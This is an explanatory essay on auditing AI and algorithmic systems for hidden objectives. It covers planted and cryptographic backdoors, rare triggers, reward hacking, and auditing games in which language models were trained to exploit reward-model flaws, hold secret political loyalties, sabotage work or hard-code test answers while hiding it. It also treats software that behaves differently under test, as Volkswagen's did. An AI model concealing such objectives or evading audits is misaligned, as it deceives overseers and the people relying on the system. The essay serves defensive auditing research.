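Sometimes a system's owner knows about the hidden objective. An agency might tell its overseers that a model looks for fraud when its managers have set it to cut spending, or a manufacturer might deceive a regulator, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests. Somebody had to ask for such an objective, so specifications, emails or invoices probably mention it, and the code or the training labels usually contain a term for it. Behaviour may be the weakest evidence in these cases, since the owner often decides what testers see.

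A supplier or an insider can also plant an objective without the owner's knowledge. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. Snoogle builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer. It then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which alters a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. Evidence of the backdoor would be in Snoogle's build records and accounts, in training examples that nobody can explain, or in code with no obvious purpose, rather than in the bank's own documents. The behavioural sign is a decision that changes when an irrelevant detail does, but a tester would see it only by changing the right detail.

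Training can also produce an objective that nobody intended. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions software that learned to play a boat-racing game but never finished the course, because a bug let it score more by crashing round in circles. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its owner's email infrastructure while protecting a secret for somebody else. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it later. For example, a traffic controller meant to send cars wherever there is room might learn to send them to the toll road if that road was always quiet in the training data.

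An accidental objective is in the model's weights, so the code may look ordinary, and the objective will not appear in any email. There may be evidence in the training data, if two things always occurred together, or in the training records, if the score rose while an independent measure of performance stayed flat. The resulting behaviour is probably easier to find than that of a planted objective, because nobody has tried to hide it.

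An accidental objective can also become a concealed one, for example when a supplier discovers that its system favours the toll road and decides not to disclose it.

### Many objectives fit the same actions

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an observed policy and tries to infer the reward function behind it, the rule that gives each outcome its reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty: many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, where the reward is zero for everything, every policy is optimal, so no behaviour can rule that reward function out.

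Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decisions. The ambiguity about the toll road does matter.

Suppose the city's controller chooses each morning between a plan that favours the approach to the toll road and a plan that favours a free road along the river. One candidate for its objective is to minimise average vehicle delay, $D$, in seconds. Another is to minimise

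$$D - 0.02\,T$$

where $T$ is the number of cars per hour on the toll road. Whenever the toll road is open, the toll plan puts 300 more cars an hour on it, so the bonus in this second objective is worth 6 seconds of average delay.

| Conditions | Delay with toll plan | Delay with river plan | Choice if only delay counts | Choice with toll bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 50 s | 56 s | Toll | Toll |
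| Toll road closed | 75 s | 58 s | River | River |
| Toll road crowded | 60 s | 57 s | River | Toll |

If the city tested the controller on 90 ordinary days and one day with the toll road closed, the controller would act identically under both objectives. Closing the road would expose only a cruder preference, such as a fixed bonus for the approach road. The two objectives disagree only on days when the toll plan is worse by less than 6 seconds. If the bonus were a tenth as large, they would disagree only when the difference was under 0.6 seconds. A weaker preference is therefore harder to find. Each biased decision also delays drivers less, but the toll road's owner might still profit greatly.

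More varied tests help narrow down the objectives a system could have. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that combining observations from several environments leaves fewer reward functions that could explain the behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes a similar point about combining different kinds of data. In the invented city, the tests leave out a crowded toll road.

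### A biased objective or bad planning?

Suppose the city waits for a crowded day and the controller picks the toll plan. This suggests a hidden objective only if the controller is good at minimising delay. If its forecasts underestimate queues on the toll road, it could have the objective the supplier advertised and still choose the wrong plan.

Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem for human behaviour. They write a policy as $\pi = p(R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is the planner, which is everything that turns the reward into actions, including mistakes. An observer sees only $\pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, since a planner can produce $\pi$ regardless of the reward.

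The usual way out would be to prefer the simplest explanation, and their main result is that simplicity does not help. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. An explanation that consists of the policy itself plus a reward of zero contains almost nothing else, so it is among the simplest available, and it is useless. Simplicity cannot distinguish an objective from its opposite either. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with the negative of that reward. Then

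$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A controller that competently minimises delay takes the same actions as one that aims to maximise delay but always picks the worst action for that goal. The second description is barely longer than the first, because it adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define. They conclude that an observer must add assumptions that cannot be drawn from the observations, and that watching the same agent in more environments does not necessarily remove the problem.

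With software, a tester can sometimes get those assumptions from another source. If the controller produces queue forecasts, the city can compare them with the actual queues. If the forecasts for crowded days were accurate and the controller chose the toll plan anyway, bad planning is no longer a good explanation. In conventional optimisation software, an engineer can read the planner and the objective separately in the code. A neural network does not separate them, so conclusions about its objective depend more on what the tester assumes about its competence. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong assumption about planning led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the assumption improved.

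### Putting probabilities on objectives

A tester who cannot identify a single objective can still work out how probable each candidate is. Suppose the city initially gives the toll bonus a probability of 1%. Ordinary days leave this unchanged, however many there are, because both candidate objectives lead to the same choice. But suppose that on crowded days a biased controller picks the toll plan 90% of the time, and an unbiased one does so 5% of the time because of forecasting errors. Each toll choice on a crowded day then multiplies the odds of bias by 18. The probability rises to 15% after one such choice, 77% after two and 98% after three.

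This calculation assumes the errors are independent from day to day. If one forecasting fault recurs on every crowded day, three toll choices are the same mistake observed three times, and the city should be much less confident.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian reasoning of this kind to language models. They take a model before and after training towards some objective, and have both versions continue the same piece of text. Call the trained version's continuation $o^+$ and the earlier version's $o^-$. The method converts each text $o$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(o)$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights $\theta$. The probability that the objective favours $o^+$ over $o^-$ is then

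$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the probability responds to a difference in reward. The method starts with a broad distribution over the weights and narrows it as more pairs of texts arrive. If the distribution stays wide, many objectives still fit.

The researchers trained the models themselves so that they could check their results against a known reward, which came from a classifier that scored the toxicity of text. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. The inferred reward scored the trained version's text higher in 75% of pairs for a model with about a billion parameters and in 77% for one with 8 billion, where guessing would give 50%. When the training had rewarded helpfulness instead, the figure was about 73% for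 both sizes.

Bou and colleagues give considerable weight to how narrow the final distribution becomes. Processing the data in five rounds, with each result as the starting point for the next, produced a far narrower distribution than a single round did. But accuracy on pairs was no better, at 75.2% with five rounds and 76.0% with one, so a narrow distribution is not proof of a correct one. In exact Bayesian updating, dividing the same data into rounds does not change the result, so any narrowing caused by the division itself would come from the method's approximations.

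Their other checks are more convincing. They trained the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from later rounds, its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce meaningless fragments without toxic words, such as "Edit. And". Training on an inferred objective can therefore expose errors in it. The researchers also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to pick out the resulting texts. Ranking texts by the method's uncertainty about the reward placed one of these above a text from an unaltered prompt 86% to 88% of the time, compared with only 55% to 58% for an ordinary toxicity score.

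This is still some way from finding a hidden objective in a product a city has bought. The researchers had chosen the objective themselves. An auditor following their method would need a version of the model from before the relevant training, which a supplier may well refuse to provide. A weighted sum also cannot represent a rule such as "favour the toll road when it is slightly slower" unless one of the numbers in $\phi$ already captures that condition. Bou and colleagues divided their data into rounds in advance. Choosing each new test to separate the remaining candidate objectives would help the city most, but they leave that step for future work.

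### Rare triggers

A planted objective could depend on a particular condition, known as a trigger. A traffic engineer might think to test a crowded toll road, but if the trigger is a condition nobody would guess, a tester may have no better option than to run a great many cases.

Suppose the trigger appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of test cases and the tests are independent. The chance of missing it in all of $m$ tests is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is close to $e^{-\varepsilon m}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. To reduce that chance to $\eta$, the tester needs about

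$$m \approx \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. If the trigger appears in one case in 10,000, a 95% chance of meeting it at least once takes about 30,000 tests, and a 99% chance takes about 46,000. For a trigger that appears in one case in a million, even 95% takes three million.

Whether 30,000 is a lot depends on what counts as a case. A computer can easily score 30,000 made-up benefit claims. If a case is a whole day of the city's traffic, 30,000 cases would take 82 years on the street. Watching 400 junctions at once does not make this 400 times faster if the trigger affects the whole city, as a public holiday does. A simulator is much quicker, but if its makers left the trigger out, $\varepsilon$ is zero and no number of runs will be enough.

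The tester also has to recognise the triggered case. If an unbiased controller makes an odd choice once in 1,000 cases, 30,000 tests will produce about 30 innocent odd choices and an average of three triggered ones. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models that researchers had trained to have secret loyalties. In samples of 20 outputs, human reviewers confirmed the planted behaviour in 40% to 70%, depending on the model. But baseline models also gave some loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did so 70% of the time. A trigger that works only half the time also doubles the number of tests needed to see it work once.

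### Proofs that some tests must fail

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, calculates how far rare triggers can throw off an estimate of harm. The trigger appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of test cases and a larger share $\delta$ of real ones. Nobody needs to be hiding anything for this to happen. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose developers test it mostly in dry weather, and whose owner lives somewhere snowy. Let $L$ be the difference in average harm between triggered cases and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1. However a tester turns $m$ random test cases into an estimate of real-world harm, the expected error in the worst case is at least

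$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose a safe model and an unsafe one behave identically except when the trigger is present. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the trigger never appears in the tests, so the tester sees the same results from both models and has to give both the same estimate. Their true levels of harm differ by at least $\delta L$, so the estimate is wrong by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of them.

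Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 test cases but 1 in 10 real cases, and always causes the maximum harm. The unsafe model's average harm is then 0.1 higher than the safe model's. The minimum error is about 0.023 after 1,000 tests and about 0.001 after 30,000.

Srivastava proves that choosing each test based on earlier results does not help against a trigger scattered at random across all possible inputs, because every untried input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of containing it. The minimum error is then $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, or about 0.00002 after 1,000 tests in the same example. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the error is small: a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in real use as in testing. A secret loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular, and a tester who can guess who that might be can use the guess to choose tests.

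Cryptography makes it possible to build a trigger that almost never appears in tests but is common in use. A trapdoor one-way function $f$ is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret, the trapdoor. Suppose each input has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the model misbehaves whenever $f(y) = x$. If each part is 128 bits long, a random test input will meet this condition with probability $2^{-128}$, which is effectively never. Whoever holds the trapdoor can find a matching $y$ for any $x$, and so can trigger the model every time. Srivastava states that the proof fails if the tester can compute $f$, because the tester could then pick any $y$, calculate $f(y)$ and submit the matching pair. It is plausible that a tester who can only query the model cannot compute $f$, but much less plausible if the tester can read the model's code.

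Goldwasser and colleagues give two methods for hiding a backdoor in a classifier, one from testers who can only send queries and the other from testers who can inspect everything. The first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but that software can check. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. Even a tester who can query both the original and the altered classifier has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. Someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor still could not produce a new one.

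In the construction designed to withstand full inspection, the supplier uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Even if the client examines the weights, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems about lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers a method called Random Fourier Features, in which a simple classifier learns from randomly generated features of the data. A similar result covers a type of small neural network with one hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether somebody could do the same to other popular training methods.

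### What remains possible

These worst-case results prove that somebody could build a system that certain tests cannot expose. Srivastava notes that they do not imply that ordinary trained models are like this. Some details in the preprint also need checking, because its proof about testing from the inside still contains a calculation that Srivastava started and abandoned. The bound for random tests, however, is easy to verify by hand.

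The proofs matter least for objectives that arise by accident. An accidental preference for the toll road doesn't depend on a digital signature, so a tester who varies the conditions has a fair chance of finding it, unless the system behaves differently under test. Experiments can measure how often auditors succeed in practice.

They also do not protect every planted trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, another single-author preprint, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. For the attack to work, the model must learn from those examples the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn,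 the attacker cannot install it this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret key produced a working backdoor that the defender could reconstruct. When the key was hard to learn, the attacker got no working backdoor and the defender could not reconstruct the key's rule.

The defender's examples must include inputs that trigger the backdoor, which usually come from attack exercises or from investigating a past attack. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful for identifying what triggers a known backdoor than for finding out whether a model has one. It also does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, which a supplier plants through the random numbers or the weights.

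A client can take precautions against such backdoors without having to detect them. It can supply the random numbers itself and require a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program. Producing this proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. The approach suits a supplier that provides only computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the client is also paying for the supplier's expertise, as a city buying a traffic controller would be. A little extra training after delivery does not reliably remove backdoors, because the signature-based ones can survive it.

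The client can also add random noise to every input before the classifier receives it, which can disrupt a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input. But the client has to know roughly how large those changes could be, and a supplier that knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it. The bank could do something similar by rounding every loan request to the nearest £100, which would remove the last digits that Snoogle's customers had paid to change.

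In the toll road case, if the controller is conventional optimisation software, an engineer who reads its objective function will probably find a toll bonus sooner than a tester who waits for crowded days to observe its behaviour. This assumes that the supplier hands over the same code that runs the lights.

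## How often do auditors find an objective that was planted?

Worst-case proofs don't show how often a competent auditor would find the kind of hidden objective someone might actually build. An ordinary alignment audit, which investigates whether an AI model has undesired objectives, can't show this either, because when auditors find nothing, nobody knows whether the model has none or they missed one. Researchers avoid this problem with an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a particular hidden objective, a second team investigates the model without knowing what the objective is, and the first team checks the answer.

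### The first game

Developers often finish training a language model using a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's predictions are sometimes wrong, and a language model can learn to exploit these mistakes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted this as the hidden objective by training a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to hide that it does so.

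Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model from published parts. The training documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as biases towards film recommendations, needless decimal places and chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to exploit all but five of these biases. It exploited the remaining five as well, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

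Four teams of people investigated the original model, and three found the objective. With so few teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%, assuming the teams were interchangeable.

Asking the model directly did not work, but two indirect methods sometimes did. In one, the tester has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, and 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases. In the other, the model continues a text about an assistant that has been behaving strangely, and 11.4% of the continuations did. At a rate of 1.2%, a batch of 100 samples has about a 70% chance of containing at least one revealing message, but somebody has to read the whole batch and notice it.

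Other auditors looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations into "features" that each tend to respond to a particular theme. The researchers had trained this autoencoder on the documents about the biases, an advantage an outside auditor might not have.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that won the same game in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability (methods for reading a model's internals) and a search through the training data. If attempts were independent, four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time.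 Pooling many attempts did no better than that, which suggests that picking out the right finding was also difficult. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

The two indirect methods almost stopped working on the rebuilt model, although it had the same objective as the first. One of them had worked in one sample out of nine on the first model. After training against confession, the rebuilt model hardly ever revealed its objective, even to a questioner who already knew it. A standard sparse autoencoder still gave a hint, because one feature became active when the model exploited several quite different biases. But that feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers did not test whether an audit team would have understood it.

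### Fifty-six models and one investigator

A fair comparison of auditing tools needs more than one target. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, chose 14 behaviours and used two methods to plant each one and two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others depend on the circumstances, so one set of models slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise.

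The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target model until it had written a fixed amount of text, then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour, and the researchers made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
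| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent removes the formatting that marks a conversation, so the target simply continues the text. In prefilling, the agent writes the first few words of the target's answer. Both methods rely on the target having learned to keep its secret mainly while answering as an assistant. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Steering is a white-box method that adds a fixed pattern to the target's activations, here meant to make its answers more honest.

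These success rates are generous in one respect, because the agent did not have to identify which of its ten guesses was right. Every model also had a planted objective, so the table does not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Half the models learned it from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. On the models trained on documents, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. On these, the average success rate across all the tools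 was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The high figures are probably partly due to the tool suiting the way the models were trained. A model trained on documents about its behaviour is likely to reveal that behaviour when it writes a document. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their groups future models will most resemble. A buyer who does not know how a supplier trained its model should probably plan on the lower figures.

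Suppose a city believes there is a 10% chance that an AI agent it wants to buy has a hidden objective. It commissions an audit that never raises a false alarm and finds a hidden objective 58% of the time when there is one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. With a 22% detection rate, it falls only to 8%, a reduction that hardly justifies the audit's fee.

### Why the white-box tools helped less

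The agent also had tools for looking inside the target: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, a "logit lens" that shows which words a model is tending towards partway through its calculation, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was three or four points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

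An extra tool could make the agent a worse auditor because the agent had a limited budget and could waste it. Honesty steering often made a model falsely admit to misconduct, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. They also tended to adopt theories from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours.

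Agents also ignored good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never used it, which is largely why the helper made such a difference.

Sometimes an agent had the evidence but did not understand it. One set of models cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder identified a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a very good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles.

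When an agent did follow a clue, it could do very well. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 with text completion and a helper, so even here it did not strictly need to examine the model's internals.

The agent found a different kind of clue in the models that praise Anthropic's researchers. When it had them write users' messages, they wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, because their training had included many such people. The agent then tested how the models treated staff from different companies. A utility could similarly have its maintenance-request assistant write typical incoming requests. If one contractor's name kept coming up, the auditors would have reason to check whether the assistant treats that contractor differently.

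### Telling saboteurs from clean models

An auditor who flags every model will never miss one with a planted objective, so a useful auditing game also needs models without one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two had not. The auditor, a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, worked with an automated agent and had two hours.

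He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so the result is encouraging but not overwhelming. The saboteurs were also easy to detect, since nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage or recognise a test.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and nearly always flagged it in its notes on individual conversations. But it condensed about 2,100 conversations into a summary and a set of average scores, and the incriminating ones were lost among many examples of erratic behaviour. The human found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An operator who receives only an audit's summary could miss such evidence too, so it is worth also asking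 for the worst cases.

### A loyalty that stayed hidden until the auditor had a name

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* used much harder targets, language models that favoured a particular politician only in narrow circumstances. The researchers tried five fixed sets of black-box tests, including direct questions, prefilling and text completion, and varied how much the auditor knew beforehand.

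Auditors made no confirmed detections in about 3,150 responses from seven trained models. Some knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, some knew to look for a secret loyalty, and some also knew what circumstances triggered it. They used a modest number of hand-written prompts, so a more inventive tester might have done better.

Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the detection rate rose to 17% (5 of 30 responses) for the best combination of test and model, but stayed at zero for many others.

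Even an auditor who has a name must watch for false alarms, such as the loyal-looking answers that untrained models gave to extreme prompts. Models also claim secret loyalties they do not have when asked leading questions. In the study, a language model judged the responses to the fixed tests and flagged 106 of them, but the researchers found that only 71 of these were genuine.

Swapping the beneficiary is a good way to test whether a model is loyal to one politician or just giving in to extreme prompts. The researchers repeated their tests on one model with the names of four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. The loyalty appeared in 18% of responses for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. If the model had just been giving in, the five rates should have been about the same. This is only moderate evidence, because the samples were small, with 50 responses for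 the real beneficiary, and the margins of error overlap. The auditor in these tests also knew the beneficiary and the trigger. When the researchers used Petri for a similar comparison with the name alone, they could not distinguish the real beneficiary from the others.

An auditor who doesn't know who a hidden objective benefits could test a list of candidates. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 20 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor would have to hold and judge 20,000 conversations. A city has an advantage because the list of organisations that would profit from its traffic lights is fairly short and mostly public.

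### Reading the training data

In the same study, the researchers had more success examining the models' training data. They mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones, took 100 at random from each mixture, and had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not tell the rating model about the politician.

| Planted share of the training data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, planted |
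|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person can easily read three flagged conversations, and finding one that was planted is enough to start an investigation. So inspecting the data worked, although every test run without a name on the finished model had failed.

The numbers are tiny, though. In each sample in the table, two innocent conversations got the top rating, or roughly 2% of the innocent ones. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. If only a few hundred were planted, an inspector would need another way to sort the flagged conversations, such as looking for names or phrases that recur among them. Somebody could also write planted data that looks harmless, and the researchers warn that subtler methods might evade this kind of inspection entirely.

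### Does an auditor need to see inside?

These results bear on a dispute about how much access auditors need. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that black-box testing is not enough. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so their findings depend on which ones they choose. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also cannot tell whether good behaviour comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box access, as well as "outside-the-box" access to the source code, documentation, training data and results of the developer's own tests.

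The argument for white-box access is about what an auditor could find, and somebody with full access can run every black-box test as well. AuditBench's three best tools were all black-box, but that does not refute the argument, because AuditBench measured what one small AI agent found with particular tools on a fixed budget. Some of its black-box tools also need more access than a customer usually gets. A council that buys an assistant with a chat window probably cannot strip out the conversation's formatting or write the first words of the assistant's answers.

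AuditBench supports the practical claim that an auditor with limited time will currently find more by trying many different prompts than by using interpretability tools without much practice, but the 58% figure is weak evidence that black-box access is sufficient.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This lets the auditor observe the system's real outputs and use the same test however the system works internally. Reading a supplier's documents without running the system would not allow either.

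Later work has already cast doubt on the ranking of tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better way to steer models towards honesty. On AuditBench's document-trained models, it found the planted behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty steering and 42% to 44% for no steering. The access was the same, so the improvement came from the tool. The document-trained models are the easier half, so the result may not hold for the rest.

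In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. Attaching the adapter to a model makes it describe its own behaviour. In their comparison on AuditBench, this raised the success rate to 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. With the adapter, the rebuilt reward-model exploiter described 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. An auditor could easily report these biases and miss what they have in common.

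The adapter also raised false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that deliberately underperformed in tests, and 33.0% of the responses described such behaviour. But 15.8% of responses from models with other planted behaviours did too, so a single such response only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

The most recent of these methods can help auditors find behaviours with rare triggers. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small part of its weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden circumstance tends to pick it up faster than one that does not. The auditor has to guess the behaviour but does not need to know the trigger.

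Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models, with a hidden behaviour in one model of each pair. Their method could tell the two apart, but ten kinds of prompting attack could not. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary model, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. They had chosen those seven because the models showed their behaviour clearly, and they have not yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

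They also tried it on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that one publicly available model sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training only 5% of the adjustable weights produced this behaviour at 64% of the level reached by training all of them. For two behaviours that the search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

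On balance, Casper and colleagues' position looks right for language models, though the best support for it comes from outside-the-box access. Access to training data helped auditors in both the first game and the secret-loyalty study. The secret-loyalty study included no white-box tests, so nobody knows whether those would have identified the politician.

### Scoring models and controllers

All of these games used language models, so applying the results to a benefit-scoring model or a traffic controller takes some inference.

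The methods that did best on AuditBench mostly do not transfer to scoring models and controllers. A scoring model has no assistant role to step out of and cannot write the next user's message. But an auditor may be able to read the whole system. If the model is a list of 30 weighted fields, it can favor one landlord only if some field identifies that landlord's tenants, directly or through something like a postcode. If the controller is conventional software, a toll bonus is a term in a formula. Auditors cannot read larger models this way, such as combinations of thousands of decision trees, even when they have every line.

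Swapping the beneficiary transfers very well to civic and infrastructure AI. An auditor can take 100,000 claims, change only the landlord's name in each, and compare the scores. Because the outputs are numbers, the auditor doesn't need a fallible judge to decide whether a response sounds loyal. For the invented city's controller, the auditor can swap the toll road with a free road of the same length and capacity in the input data. If the controller minimizes only delay, it should still send the same traffic to whichever road is better placed, but if it has a toll bonus, the traffic will shift with the toll road.

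Inspecting a model's weights will not reveal an objective that somebody planted in the training labels. If managers quietly record expensive claims as fraudulent and then train a model on those records, the model will predict the records accurately, and its weights will look like those of any fraud model. Inspecting the weights of the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness would not have revealed the problem either. An inspector would instead take a sample of the training records and check whether the labels are true. Whether a city or an outside auditor has a right to see those records is partly a legal question.

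A public body can also run its own auditing game, which should be fairly cheap with conventional software. The city could have an independent engineer make 20 copies of the controller, leave ten unchanged, and give the other ten toll bonuses of different sizes. Its testers would then examine all 20 without knowing which were which. They might catch every bonus worth six seconds of average delay, miss most of those worth half a second, and wrongly flag one clean copy. The city would then know roughly how large a bonus its tests could detect, and how much to worry if they flagged the supplier's real controller. It would not learn how well the tests detect kinds of objective the engineer had not thought to plant.

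## What if the system behaves differently when it is tested?

The auditing games relied on the assumption that a model behaves the same way during a test as in ordinary use, and the city's trial with 20 copies of its controller would rely on it too. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when they were tested. The researchers who exposed this used a method that testers of public AI systems can copy.

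### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

American regulators certify a car by running it through a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory and measuring its exhaust. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels detected this test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases.

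Researchers found the gap without looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to tell European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real use, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on Californian highways, city streets and hills.

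Two of the cars also went through the official laboratory cycle, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, against a limit of about 0.043. On the road, one of these two emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times as much.

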